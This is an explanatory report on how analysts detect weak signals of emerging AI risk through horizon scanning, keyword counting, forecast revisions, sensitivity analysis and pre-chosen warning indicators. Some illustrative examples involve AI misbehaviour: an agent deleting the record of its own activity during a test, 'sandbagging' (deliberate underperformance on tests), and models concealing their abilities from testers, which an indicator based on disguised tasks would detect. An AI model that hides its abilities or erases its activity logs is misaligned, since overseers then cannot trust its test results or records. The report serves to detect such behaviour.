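# Detecting Weak Signals of Emerging AI Risk in Repeated Forecasts and Sensitivity Checks

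## What weak signals, forecasts and sensitivity checks are

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. People who study AI risks look for weak signals because a dangerous change could come quickly, and waiting for clear evidence may leave little time to act. Early evidence gives people more time, but it usually has several possible explanations, most of them harmless.

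Analysts work with evidence of this kind in several ways. Some practise horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of change, usually by a panel of experts. Some choose warning indicators, quantities or events that they name in advance and whose change should raise concern. Others follow how forecasters revise their forecasts, or re-run a forecasting model under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. It is less clear whether an analyst could repeat that last exercise on each new version of a forecast and watch a signal grow stronger, partly because "signal" and "stronger" each have more than one meaning.

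### Ansoff's definition and his graded response

The term "weak signals" comes from business strategy. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, started from the oil crisis of the 1970s. Most of the companies that the crisis surprised had modern forecasting and planning systems, yet a lack of such systems was the usual explanation for why sudden changes had been overtaking large companies since the early 1950s.

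The management theorist Igor Ansoff thought that if firms wait until their information is good enough to plan with, they will keep meeting crises unprepared, but if they accept vague information, they cannot plan in any detail. In 1982, he and two colleagues described a weak signal as an early sign of a change expected to matter a great deal, although nobody can yet explain how it will have its effect, how large the effect will be or what specific response would suit it (quoted in Venugopal, 2025, *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory*).

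That definition requires the observer to already expect a large impact. Later writers mostly relaxed it. *What is a weak signal?* (Dufva, 2019) describes the issue behind the signal as only potentially emerging and says it may become significant. This looser definition is more usable because an analyst looking at an odd result has no way of knowing whether its impact will be large.

Ansoff also described how knowledge of a threat improves. Uskali (2005), in *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*, lists his five stages, and an invented case from AI may make them easier to follow:

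1. There is a sense of threat. Testers feel uneasy about a new model's results on security tasks.
2. The source of the threat is known. The unease comes from the model's skill at finding flaws in software.
3. The shape of the threat is concrete. The testers can name the kind of network that the model could break into.
4. The possible responses are understood. Engineers know which defences would work.
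5. The outcome of a response is forecastable. They can estimate how much damage those defences would prevent.

Ansoff tied a graded response to these stages. While a threat is still vague, a firm takes cheap steps, watching its surroundings more closely and taking stock of its own strengths. As the threat becomes clearer, the firm reduces its exposure and makes itself more flexible. It makes detailed plans and takes expensive action only once it understands the threat well enough to choose between responses. Early mistakes therefore cost little, because if the threat disappears at the second stage, the firm has paid for little more than some monitoring.

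The scheme is sensible in principle but hard to use, because somebody has to decide which stage the evidence has reached, and Ansoff left no reliable way to measure that. Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that his concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Uskali adds that Ansoff presented no research results to support the theory. It is probably best to use the five stages to ask what an analyst still doesn't know, and to leave open whether real threats pass through them in order.

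### Hiltunen's three dimensions

Elina Hiltunen, a Finnish futures researcher, noticed that people who argued about weak signals were often talking about different things. She split the idea into three dimensions, which Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022) summarise in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*. The first is the visible sign, such as a news story, a photograph or a rumour. The second is the underlying issue, meaning how far the thing itself has spread. The third is interpretation, or what the observer takes the sign to mean for the future.

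Hiltunen's own example was a Finnish newspaper story reporting that twelve shops in the clothing chain H&M had started to sell second-hand clothes. The visible sign was fairly strong, since the story filled a quarter of a page in a paper that one Finn in five read. The issue was small, involving about 1% of the chain's shops. Hiltunen could not tell whether to interpret it as a shift in retailing or a passing experiment. Considering all three, she judged the sign to be weak overall.

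On this account, a sign strengthens when any one of the three dimensions rises, even if the others do not. If two hundred newspapers report that one AI system misbehaved in one test, the sign becomes far more visible, but the issue itself has not grown. Conversely, a behaviour can spread through many systems without anyone publishing anything about it. The claim that a signal is getting stronger is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which dimension has grown.

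Two of the dimensions can be measured by counting. Following an earlier proposal, Ebadi and colleagues measured visibility by how often a term occurs in a body of text, and the spread of the issue by how many documents contain it. A weak signal is then a term that is still rare on both measures but growing fast. Applied to 21,590 publications on hypersonic flight, the method produced 442 signals of various strengths, which senior scientists in the field then checked and interpreted.

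It is also where observers differ most. A result that surprises a minister may already be familiar to an engineer. Venugopal describes a long-running dispute over whether weak signals exist independently of the person looking for them, and suggests that one person can see a weak signal where another sees noise. Hiltunen's model narrows this dispute but doesn't settle it. Anyone can count the events and reports, at least in principle, so the disagreement is over what they mean for the future.

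### Noise, trends, wild cards and warning indicators

During a test, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might delete the record of its own activity. Several words could describe this event.

The observation may be noise, meaning variation that carries no information about the change in question. For example, the agent may have been clearing disk space. A weak signal and noise can look identical when first observed. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, point out that most data contain errors and random variation, so analysts rarely raise an alarm over a single anomaly. They look for further evidence, which may also be ambiguous, and the matter may become clear only as evidence accumulates.

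A trend is a sustained movement across many observations. If testers had recorded deletions for two years and the rate had climbed steadily, they would have a trend and could project it forward, which they can't do from a single deletion. Some writers treat a trend as the last stage of a weak signal, but there is no agreed point at which a signal becomes a trend.

A wild card is a possible event of low probability and high impact. It either lies in the future or comes as a shock in the present, whereas a weak signal is something an observer can already see that may hint at what is coming. Writers have often confused the two. Hiltunen reviewed events that others had called wild cards and judged that most were gradual changes people had failed to notice, such as the move from horses to cars. Her sorting was subjective, as she admitted, but it is a fair warning that a surprise may be due more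 to the observer's inattention than to the speed of events.

A warning indicator differs from a weak signal in that somebody chose it in advance. If the testers had written down beforehand that more than one deletion in every thousand runs would be a reason for concern, the deletion rate would be a warning indicator. The same deletion is a weak signal if they noticed it by chance and only then tried to explain it. An indicator is harder to dismiss once it moves, but it can only detect the kinds of problem that somebody has already thought of.

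### Why signals look clear afterwards

In the best-known study of missed warnings, *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could have had so many warnings and still been so unprepared for the Japanese attack of December 1941. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could predict most of Japan's diplomatic moves. RAND, the American policy institute where she was a researcher, credits her in *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) with the explanation that the signals were lost amid the noise.

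Much of what Wohlstetter called noise was reasonable evidence for things that did not happen. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other reports suggested an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier warnings of an imminent attack had been false alarms (warnings not followed by the change they warned of), and they had made America less alert. Planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

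Wohlstetter worked largely from 39 volumes of congressional hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. The obituary also lists rivalry between the Army and the Navy, a scattered system for passing on intelligence, and wishful thinking among the causes. It quotes her on the central difficulty: "After the event, of course, a signal is always clear". A historian who knows that the bombs fell on Hawaii can search the files for every message about Hawaii, but the officers of 1941 had all the messages in front of them and nothing to mark which ones would matter.

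Ansoff's account of how organisations handle information fits this history fairly well. He thought that news had to pass three filters before it could affect a decision. The organisation's surveillance methods had to pick it up, the people who received it had to find it believable, and those in power had to allow it to be considered. By Wohlstetter's account, the surveillance was good and the trouble came at the later filters.

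Hindsight is a problem for research on weak signals too. Venugopal notes that most studies claiming to detect weak signals use illustrative cases whose outcome was already known, and found no long-running study that followed detection through to action and benefit. A fair test would start from all the candidates that looked plausible at the time, and there can be many. Uskali read 87 stories from one day's issue of a Finnish business newspaper and marked 32 weak signals in them, relying on his experience as a journalist. The base rate is the proportion of such candidates that turn out to signal a real change. If it is low, even a careful analyst will raise many false alarms. A correct warning is also of little use unless it leaves enough lead time, the interval between the warning and the change.

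### Forecasts, vintages and sensitivity analysis

A forecast turns scattered evidence into a claim about dates. In a probabilistic forecast, the forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of picking one. Suppose a forecaster puts a 10% chance on some AI capability arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. The median arrival date is the end of 2032, because the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The median need not be the most likely year, and this forecaster still thinks the capability could arrive by the end of 2028.

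A vintage is one dated version of a forecast or model, together with the data and assumptions behind it at that date. If our forecaster gives a new median of mid-2031 six months later, the forecast revision is a shift of eighteen months towards the present. This comparison is valid only if both vintages concern the same event, which they don't if the forecaster has loosened the definition of the capability in the meantime.

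Forecasting AI progress also requires a way to measure it, such as the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per AI model. The score puts models on a common scale but cannot show which of a model's skills have improved.

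Some forecasts come from judgement alone and some from a model, a set of rules that turns inputs into an answer. A model parameter is a number in those rules that the modeller has to estimate or assume. In a deliberately crude example, the time horizon today is 16 hours, the capability of interest needs a horizon of 2,048 hours (about a working year), and the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The parameter is the doubling time. If the modeller sets it at six months, the capability arrives in 42 months, because getting from 16 to 2,048 hours takes seven doublings.

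A sensitivity analysis consists of changing such inputs or assumptions and recording how much the output changes. With a doubling time of four months the capability arrives in 28 months, and with eight months it takes 56. Changing the doubling time by two months in either direction therefore shifts the forecast by more than a year. The modeller could also change the horizon the capability is assumed to need. Making it eight times as long adds three doublings, or another 18 months at the original pace. More formal ways of measuring sensitivity all start from comparisons like these.

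The modeller learned which assumptions the forecast depends on without using any new information about the world. If the result changes a lot when those assumptions change, the forecast is fragile, but that does not mean AI has become more dangerous.

### More capable, more harmful, or only a changed forecast

People often use the term "warning sign" for three kinds of evidence. A new model with a longer time horizon is a sign that AI has become more capable. A confirmed report that criminals used an AI system to break into a hospital's records is a sign that AI is causing harm. When a group of forecasters moves its median arrival date forward by a year, that is a sign that they have changed their minds.

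Capability, harm and forecasts can each change without the others. A more capable model may do no damage because its developer controls it tightly. Harm can rise without any gain in capability if more people get hold of an old model or somebody finds a new way to misuse it. Forecasters may revise their forecasts because they have corrected a mistake in their code or heard a persuasive argument, even though the systems they are forecasting have not changed.

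Analysts also risk counting the same evidence twice. If a model does unexpectedly well on a test and forecasters shorten their timelines because of it, an analyst who lists the score and the revision as separate signals has counted one observation twice.

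## How horizon scanning works and how its past picks turned out

People have to notice a signal before they can ask whether it is growing stronger. A horizon scan, which looks for such signals, may rely on a panel of experts, software that sorts large amounts of text, or both.

*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes two purposes of horizon scanning. In exploratory scanning, people look for issues that nobody has listed yet. In issue-centred scanning, they start with a list of issues and look for further signs that would confirm or undermine each one. Only issue-centred scanning follows the same issue over time, but the best-known scans are exploratory.

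### How a panel scan works

The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run a global scan every year since 2009 and publish the results in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. They want to reduce the chance that a major change catches conservationists unprepared. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* gives the introduction of biofuels in America and Europe as an example.

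The organisers of any scan begin by setting its scope, which includes the question, the period it covers, who will take part and who will use the results. When the US Forest Service ran a trial scan on "natural resources and the environment", it found the subject too broad and narrowed it to "forests". An AI panel would have to make a similar choice between, say, "AI risk" and "AI systems that conceal their abilities from testers".

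In the conservation scans, about 25 experts spend several months reading papers, reports and websites and going to conferences. Each sends the organiser short summaries of two to five issues. A good candidate is new, plausible and potentially important for conservation worldwide. The organiser circulates all the summaries without their authors' names, and the experts score them anonymously, in some years on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

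Panellists also record whether they had heard of each issue before. Wintle and colleagues recommend this because, in their experience, panels drift towards issues that are important but already well known. The organiser can use the answers to remove those issues.

The highest-scoring issues form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each panellist investigates around five of these issues, looking for evidence on both sides. Nobody investigates an issue they submitted. The organiser usually assigns issues to non-specialists, because they should have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will contribute what they know anyway. At least two or three people check each issue before the whole group meets.

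At the workshop, the panel discusses the issues one by one, still without knowing who proposed them. A panellist may point out that an apparently new issue is an old one under another name. The panellists then score the shortlist again in private, and the 15 highest-scoring issues go forward for publication. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, the sixteenth in the series, 32 panellists reduced 96 topics to 15 in this way. The next year's 15 included new AI tools, according to *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, a summary by UNEP-WCMC, a United Nations conservation centre that took part.

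The private scoring comes from the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and why, and then answer again. Because the scores are private, senior people have less influence over them, and panellists can change their minds without having to admit it. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which Delphi groups made better forecasts and judgements than groups in ordinary meetings. They also acknowledge an old complaint that the method's results are opinions mistaken for systematic prediction.

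An average score can hide a divided panel. If half the panellists give an issue 900 and the other half give it 100, its average is 500, the same as if everyone had given it 500. Organisers can look for splits like this with Kendall's W, which measures how closely people's rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

Comparing sixteen annual lists is a poor way to find issues that are gaining strength, because an issue that gains strength also becomes better known and is then no longer new enough to qualify for the scan. It can return only after a step change, which *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* defines as a considerable and rapid increase in intensity. An issue may therefore disappear from the lists because it faded or because it became well known. To tell which, an analyst would need to keep monitoring past picks separately.

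### The OECD's method for emerging critical risks

Governments have to decide what to prepare for, so they need more than a list of 15 topics. In 2025, *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a longer procedure for threats that cross national borders. It begins with horizon scanning, but adds patent analysis, crowd forecasting and generative AI to the usual reading.

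These sources miss different things. Companies often file for a patent before they have a product to sell, so patents can give early notice of a technology, but they reveal little about work that companies keep secret. Crowd forecasting combines many people's estimates of the probability of a precisely worded event, so it only covers events that somebody has already thought of and written a question about.

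The OECD next uses structured exercises to think through how a risk might develop. One is the futures wheel. Suppose a scan has picked up early signs that AI agents can break into computer networks with little human help. The group writes this development in the middle of a page and its direct consequences in a ring around it, such as criminals needing fewer skilled accomplices. A second ring holds the consequences of those, such as more attacks on small hospitals. People tend to stop at the first ring unless someone makes them continue.

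In cross-impact analysis, the group lists several possible events and estimates, for each pair, how much one event would change the probability of the other if it happened. In an invented example, the group might put the chance of a serious attack on a hospital network within two years at 10%, rising to 25% if somebody publishes a highly capable hacking model and falling to 6% if hospitals replace their oldest software. The completed grid of estimates helps the group see which events most influence the others.

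Finally, the group works through scenarios, which the OECD calls "Risk-Worlds". Each describes a different future in which the risk might appear. A hospital attack would probably unfold differently depending on whether countries share information about AI incidents. The group looks for vulnerabilities and ways of managing the risk in each scenario.

The OECD intends this method to widen the range of futures that governments consider, not to predict one of them. That is reasonable, but it makes the method hard to evaluate, because if a group describes four very different futures, almost any outcome will resemble one of them.

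### What foresight teams use AI for

Many people who run these exercises now use AI themselves. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Their report, *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), found that two-thirds of the experts used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

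Most respondents used AI as a research assistant. The benefit they mentioned most often was saving time (39%), compared with 17% for processing large amounts of data. One respondent estimated that AI made the work about 10–15% faster. Only a few had built AI into the whole process, with tools that automatically collect documents and pick out possible signals.

The respondents worried most about quality. About 30% mentioned unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output, and 12% mentioned difficulty checking where an answer came from. Several thought that AI systems struggle with improbable events and disruptions because they learn from existing material. If they are right, AI is weakest at the part of scanning where help would be most valuable. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether teams with AI found more real signals than teams without it. The respondents also came from three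 professional networks, so they may not represent foresight teams in general.

In April 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about weak signals of disease outbreaks. It gave a sensible but general list, including fever-related hospital visits, social media trends and unusual animal behaviour. When they asked for signals that an outbreak would spread beyond its first location, it gave almost the same list, even though an illness can appear in one village without ever leaving it. Newer models would probably do better, but this small example shows why it is useful to check whether an answer fits the question.

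Automated scanning has a longer history in disease surveillance, where the search is narrower. Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System collects news, research and social media posts about threats to animals, plants and marine life. Registered users, with some help from machine learning, promote the important reports and discard the junk. Wintle and colleagues describe how the system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further reports showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. In response, Australia required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

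This is a rare documented case in which an early report from a scan led to a change in policy. However, people who favour scanning chose it as a success story, and the system's users already knew that oyster herpes virus was dangerous. They had to recognise a new route for a known threat, which is easier than recognising a new kind of threat.

### Finding weak signals by counting words

Software can also search for subjects that nobody has named as a concern. Ebadi and colleagues followed a method Yoon proposed in 2012 when they searched for rare, fast-growing terms related to hypersonic flight.

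The analyst divides the documents into periods and calculates two quantities for each term, the degree of visibility (DoV) and the degree of diffusion (DoD):

DoV = (TF / N) × (1 − w × (n − j))

DoD = (DF / N) × (1 − w × (n − j))

TF is the number of times the term occurs in period j, DF is the number of documents in that period that contain it, and N is the total number of documents in the period. The second bracket gives more weight to recent periods. In it, n is the number of periods and w is a small constant that Ebadi and colleagues set at 0.05.

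Suppose an analyst wants to compare two terms across four periods of AI papers, with 1,000 papers in each period. "Sandbagging", an AI system's deliberate underperformance on a test, is rare but growing fast, while "benchmark" is common and growing slowly. If w is 0.05, the weights for the four periods are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.

All the counts in this example are invented. "Sandbagging" occurs 4 times in the first period, so its visibility is 0.004 × 0.85, or 0.0034. It occurs 32 times in the last period, so its visibility rises to 0.032, which is 9.4 times as high after three steps. The cube root of 9.4 is about 2.11, so visibility grows by an average of 111% per period. The same calculation gives the other growth rates in the table.

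| | "Sandbagging" | "Benchmark" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the four periods | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 400, 420, 441, 463 |
| Average occurrences | 15 | 431 |
| Growth in visibility per period | 111% | 11% |
| Documents in the four periods | 3, 5, 9, 17 | 250, 260, 270, 281 |
| Average documents | 8.5 | 265 |
| Growth in diffusion per period | 88% | 10% |

The analyst then draws two maps. The keyword emergence map plots each term's average number of occurrences on the horizontal axis and its growth in visibility on the vertical axis. The keyword issue map plots the average number of documents containing the term against its growth in diffusion. Lines at the median of each axis divide each map into quarters. Rare, fast-growing terms fall at the top left and count as weak signals, while common, fast-growing terms fall at the top right and count as strong ones. Slow-growing terms fall in the bottom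 half, with common ones on the right and rare ones on the left.

If the median term in this collection occurs 60 times per period, appears in 30 documents and grows by 25% on both measures, "sandbagging" falls at the top left of both maps and "benchmark" at the bottom right, among terms that are well known but not strong signals. Ebadi and colleagues accept a term as a weak signal only if it qualifies on both maps, which gives some protection against a term that one author repeats fifty times in a single paper.

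Because the map is divided at the medians, half of all terms will count as "fast-growing" even if the field is not growing. A term can also move to a different quarter of the map because the use of other terms has changed, even if its own use has not. Anyone who redraws the map each year should therefore check the raw counts before concluding that a term's move means a stronger signal.

When growth is calculated as in this example, the time weight multiplies every term's growth by the same factor, so it can't change which terms fall above or below the median.

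### Why a rare term's growth rate is unstable

A few more or fewer occurrences can change a rare term's growth rate considerably. If "sandbagging" had occurred twice in the first period instead of four times, its growth rate would have been 166%, and if it had occurred eight times, 68%. Four extra occurrences of "benchmark" in the first period would have changed its growth rate by less than half a percentage point. A term that doesn't occur in the first period has no defined growth rate, because the calculation would divide by zero.

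Chance alone can easily produce differences of this size. If occurrences are independent, a count that averages 4 will typically vary by about 2 in either direction, or half its average, while a count that averages 400 will vary by about 20, or a twentieth. Real counts are probably less stable than this, since an author who uses a term once tends to use it again.

The problem gets worse when an analyst searches thousands of terms for the fastest growers. Ebadi and colleagues started with 4,366. Among that many, some rare terms will have an unusually low first count or an unusually high last one, and these terms rise to the top of the map. Many of them will slow down in the next period even if nothing in the field has changed.

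Requiring keywords to appear in a minimum number of papers makes their growth rates more reliable but shortens the analyst's lead time. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018), a study of sudden bursts of interest in AI research, kept only keywords that appeared in at least 20 papers, which left 2,770 keywords from 74,232 papers. In the example above, "sandbagging" appears in only 17 papers over the first three periods, so the same rule would have excluded it until the fourth.

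### From single words to topics

Counting terms also fails when people use different words for the same thing. One researcher may write "sandbagging" and another "strategic underperformance", and each term may look too rare to matter. Topic models are meant to solve this by grouping documents that discuss similar subjects.

Older topic models make little use of context and require the analyst to set the number of topics in advance, according to *BERTrend* (2024), which describes a newer system for following topics over time. If the analyst sets the number too low, a small new subject can disappear inside a larger one.

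Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024), in *WISDOM*, used a newer kind of topic model on 9,046 publications about underwater sensing. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The software compressed these lists, looked for dense clusters of similar texts and picked out the words that best distinguished each cluster. It could leave an unusual document outside every cluster. The system found 73 topics, labelled them automatically and examined them for weak signals.

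Domain experts wrote the search query that selected the publications, so the process is less objective and unbiased than the three researchers say. If a query leaves out a neighbouring field, the software can't find a signal there. The ability to set aside unusual documents is useful, but it can also remove an early signal, because the first paper on a new subject may resemble no other.

### How researchers test scanning software

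Researchers can test a keyword map by showing its output to experts, or by applying it to old documents and checking whether the terms it marked as weak signals later became strong ones. Ebadi and colleagues did both in their hypersonics study, using three twelve-year periods between 1985 and 2020.

Some weak signals from the earlier periods became strong, and several referred to real advances. These included "aeroshell", a rigid shell that protects spacecraft from heat, and "magnetohydrodynamics", which engineers have used to improve engine performance. But "cloud", "echo" and "throughput", which do not name technologies, also went from weak to strong. Nine other terms, including "acetylene", remained weak signals in all three periods.

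The method also missed "glider" as a weak signal, detecting it only in the last period, when it was already a strong one. Engineers had conceived of gliding hypersonic weapons more than 80 years earlier and had been developing them since the early 2000s. Ebadi and colleagues suggest that the subject may have been split between several words, or that their single database was too narrow.

The people who ran this retrospective test already knew how the field had developed. They chose the length of the time intervals and the value of w after trying alternatives and looking at the results, which makes success on the same data less impressive. A stronger test would fix those choices, publish the full list of weak signals, and compare it with what happened afterward.

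*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools built to help people at a British health scanning centre read faster. The first collects news articles in bulk. With the second, a reader marks at least three relevant documents and the software moves similar ones to the top of the list, reordering it as the reader marks more.

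Schmidt and colleagues tested the second tool on twelve of the centre's own datasets and four from outside. In principle, the tool could reduce the reading by about 65% while still finding 95% of the relevant documents (95% recall). But during a real scan, a reader doesn't know when they have reached 95%. When the researchers added a rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to 20%.

Perfect recall on this test would mean only that the software found what human readers had selected. Nobody checked whether those selections turned out to be important. The software looks for documents similar to the ones already marked, which should work well for a defined question but less well for finding something unexpected.

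### What happened to the first scan's picks

The most direct evidence about panel scanning comes from the conservation group. In 2019, Sutherland and his colleagues reviewed what had happened to the 15 topics from their first scan, conducted in 2009, and published the results in *Ten Years On*.

For each topic, they wrote a short review of its development, counted the scientific papers and news stories that mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style procedure to have experts score how much its importance had changed. Five topics appeared to have had widespread prominence and effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three had not emerged.

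A companion survey makes the picks look more impressive, because it suggests that the panel found at least some subjects before they became common knowledge in its own field. The group asked 12 conservation organisations about the topics in 2010 and again in 2018. In 2010, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. With so few respondents, each percentage represents only a handful of organisations.

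The result of 11 out of 15 is harder to judge, because the panel chose its topics from 61 candidates and the review followed only the 15 it chose. If 30 of the 46 rejected candidates also developed to a moderate degree or more, that would be 65%, against 73% for the chosen topics, and the scoring would have added very little. If only 10 of them did, the scoring would have been very useful. Checking the rejected candidates would provide this comparison and take fairly little effort.

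Other features of the review probably make the scan look more successful than it was. The people who ran the scan also ran the review. Counts of papers and news stories measure how visible a topic is, not the scale of the problem itself, such as how much plastic is in the sea. The scan may also have contributed to the attention that later counted as its success, although such an effect isn't guaranteed. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identified questions that experts had considered highly relevant but that few review articles had addressed a decade later.

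Sutherland and his colleagues wrote that five topics "appeared to have had widespread salience and effects". The wording is firmer in the South African scan of 2026, where those five "have become major global issues".

### A warning system scored like a medical test

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, more strictly evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, a service that predicted which new health technologies would have a significant impact. They treated each prediction like a diagnostic test result and compared it with experts' opinions of the technology's actual impact three to five years later.

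Unlike the conservation review, this design covers the technologies the centre dismissed as well as those it highlighted. The centre identified 71% of the technologies that experts later judged to have had an impact (sensitivity) and dismissed 73% of those judged not to have had one (specificity).

However, only 14% of the technologies that the centre expected to have an impact had one, while 98% of those it dismissed did not. The published rates and their margins of error are consistent with a sample of about 120 technologies, of which seven had an impact. If so, the centre correctly picked five of the seven, along with about thirty that did not have an impact.

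The sensitivity is very uncertain because there were so few successes to find, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The 98% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. If only about 6% of the technologies had an impact, someone who dismissed them all would have been right about 94% of the time.

Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, with two caveats. They judged it against expert opinion, which can be mistaken. Also, an early warning system may change the outcome it predicts, because its purpose is to help health services control the spread of new technologies. If managers restricted an expensive device because of a warning, the device would have little impact and the warning would count as a false alarm. In conservation, the effect may be the opposite, because a published warning can make a topic more prominent.

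The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The conservation panel's picks had ten years to develop, and the panel counted moderate effects, whereas the health centre's picks had three to five years. The health study is probably the better guide to how a long list of candidates will perform, since it included the failures. An AI safety team with a similar record would have to investigate about seven flagged developments to find one that mattered, which may be practical if each investigation takes little work. But the health study is more than twenty years old and concerned medical products, many of which go through years of trials, while a new AI ability can reach users much faster.

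### Objections and how practitioners answer them

A list of successful picks doesn't show what the panel missed. A panel could choose 15 topics that all became important and still overlook the one that did the most damage. Wintle and colleagues accept this and call for research into issues that no scan identified but that later mattered. They add that evaluations of any kind have been rare. A fair check would require someone who had not seen the old lists to write down the most important developments of the past ten years and then look for them among the panels' original candidates.

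Vague items cause a different problem because they are almost bound to come true in some form, which earns the panel credit too easily. Wintle and colleagues contrast "increase in hydropower" with "fragmentation effects of hydropower in the Andean Amazon", which is specific enough that it could turn out wrong and that readers know what to look for. In an AI scan, "AI and cybersecurity" would be about as hard to get wrong as "increase in hydropower".

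Practitioners reasonably respond that a scan is supposed to find issues before there is much evidence about them, so demanding precision at the start could remove the most valuable candidates. They also see scanning as only the first stage. Wintle and colleagues want analysts to follow it by gathering background information and then forecasting how likely events are. They suggest that combining air traffic data with disease surveillance might have helped anticipate the arrival of West Nile virus in the United States in 1999. Neither point excuses an item that is still vague two years later, when people have had time to define it.

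The choice of panellists also affects what a scan finds. Researchers organise many scans and tend to invite other researchers, and language barriers keep some people out. Organisers can recruit more widely or invite the public to submit issues, as happened in a scan of the illegal wildlife trade. Anonymous scoring reduces the influence of prominent members, but it can't add knowledge the group lacks.

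Most online searches for weak signals depend on keywords, so the analyst needs some idea of what to look for. These searches also can't reach material that is secret or behind a paywall. This is a serious limit for AI, because a company usually sees how its new model behaves before outsiders do. Well-placed members of a scanning panel may know about unpublished work, though confidentiality could prevent them from sharing it.

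Some practitioners would judge scanning by its influence instead of its accuracy. The organisers of the annual scans passed on a remark in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) that the money for their scans might be the most effective funding Britain's Natural Environment Research Council had ever provided. The council had used the results in its strategic planning. Wintle and colleagues are more cautious, saying that nobody has yet tested how well scans inform policy. Officials draw on many sources and seldom record which one changed their minds.

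## Warning indicators chosen in advance

A horizon scan ends with a list of topics. To monitor a topic, someone has to turn it into a warning indicator. The AI company Anthropic did this when it named a twofold acceleration in AI progress as a threshold. For the topic "AI systems that conceal their abilities from testers", an indicator might be the gap between a model's scores on tasks that look like a test and its scores on the same tasks presented as ordinary work.

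Choosing indicators before the data arrive removes much of an analyst's freedom to pick them in hindsight. Suppose an analyst watches 20 quantities, each with a one-in-twenty chance of moving sharply in a given year for no important reason. If they vary independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will move sharply. An analyst who waits until December and then explains the most striking movement will therefore have a chance movement to explain in most years. If the analyst published the full list in January, readers can see how many of the 20 did not move sharply.

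A good indicator gives people enough time to respond, and they can observe it and agree on whether it has moved. These requirements often conflict. Deaths from an AI-assisted attack are easy to observe but come too late. A developer's private test results may come early enough, but outsiders can't see them. An indicator should also be much more likely to move if the risk is real than if it is not, and analysts can estimate how much more likely.

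### What one indicator is worth

An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability that it moves if the risk is real, divided by the probability that it moves if the risk is not real. Suppose the risk is that a new model conceals its abilities, and the indicator is a ten-point gap between its scores on disguised and undisguised tasks. An analyst believes this gap would appear in 60% of models that conceal their abilities and in 10% of models that don't, for which the disguised tasks might just happen to be easier. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6.

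To update, the analyst multiplies the odds by this ratio. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so a ten-point gap makes the odds 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would conceal their abilities, and 30 of those would show the gap. Of the other 950, 95 would also show it. In total, 125 models would show the gap, and 30 of them (24%) would be concealing their abilities.

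The alarm raises the probability of concealment almost fivefold, but about three in four alarms would still be false because the base rate is low. If the gap doesn't appear, the probability falls to 2.3%. Choosing the probability that should trigger action is a separate decision, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

An alarm from a second indicator with the same ratio would raise the probability from 24% to 65%, but only if its false alarms had different causes from the first indicator's. If both indicators used the same disguised tasks, and those tasks were too easy, the second alarm would add little.

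Nobody has 1,000 past cases of most AI risks, so experts usually estimate both probabilities in the ratio. The hard parts are collecting their estimates and choosing which indicators to ask about.

### Canaries on a map of milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to choose indicators of major change in AI. They named the indicators after the canaries that gave coal miners early warning of bad air. They argued that expert surveys about when AI will reach some level reveal little about what to watch for in the meantime, while projects that measure current progress do not systematically examine which kinds of progress matter most.

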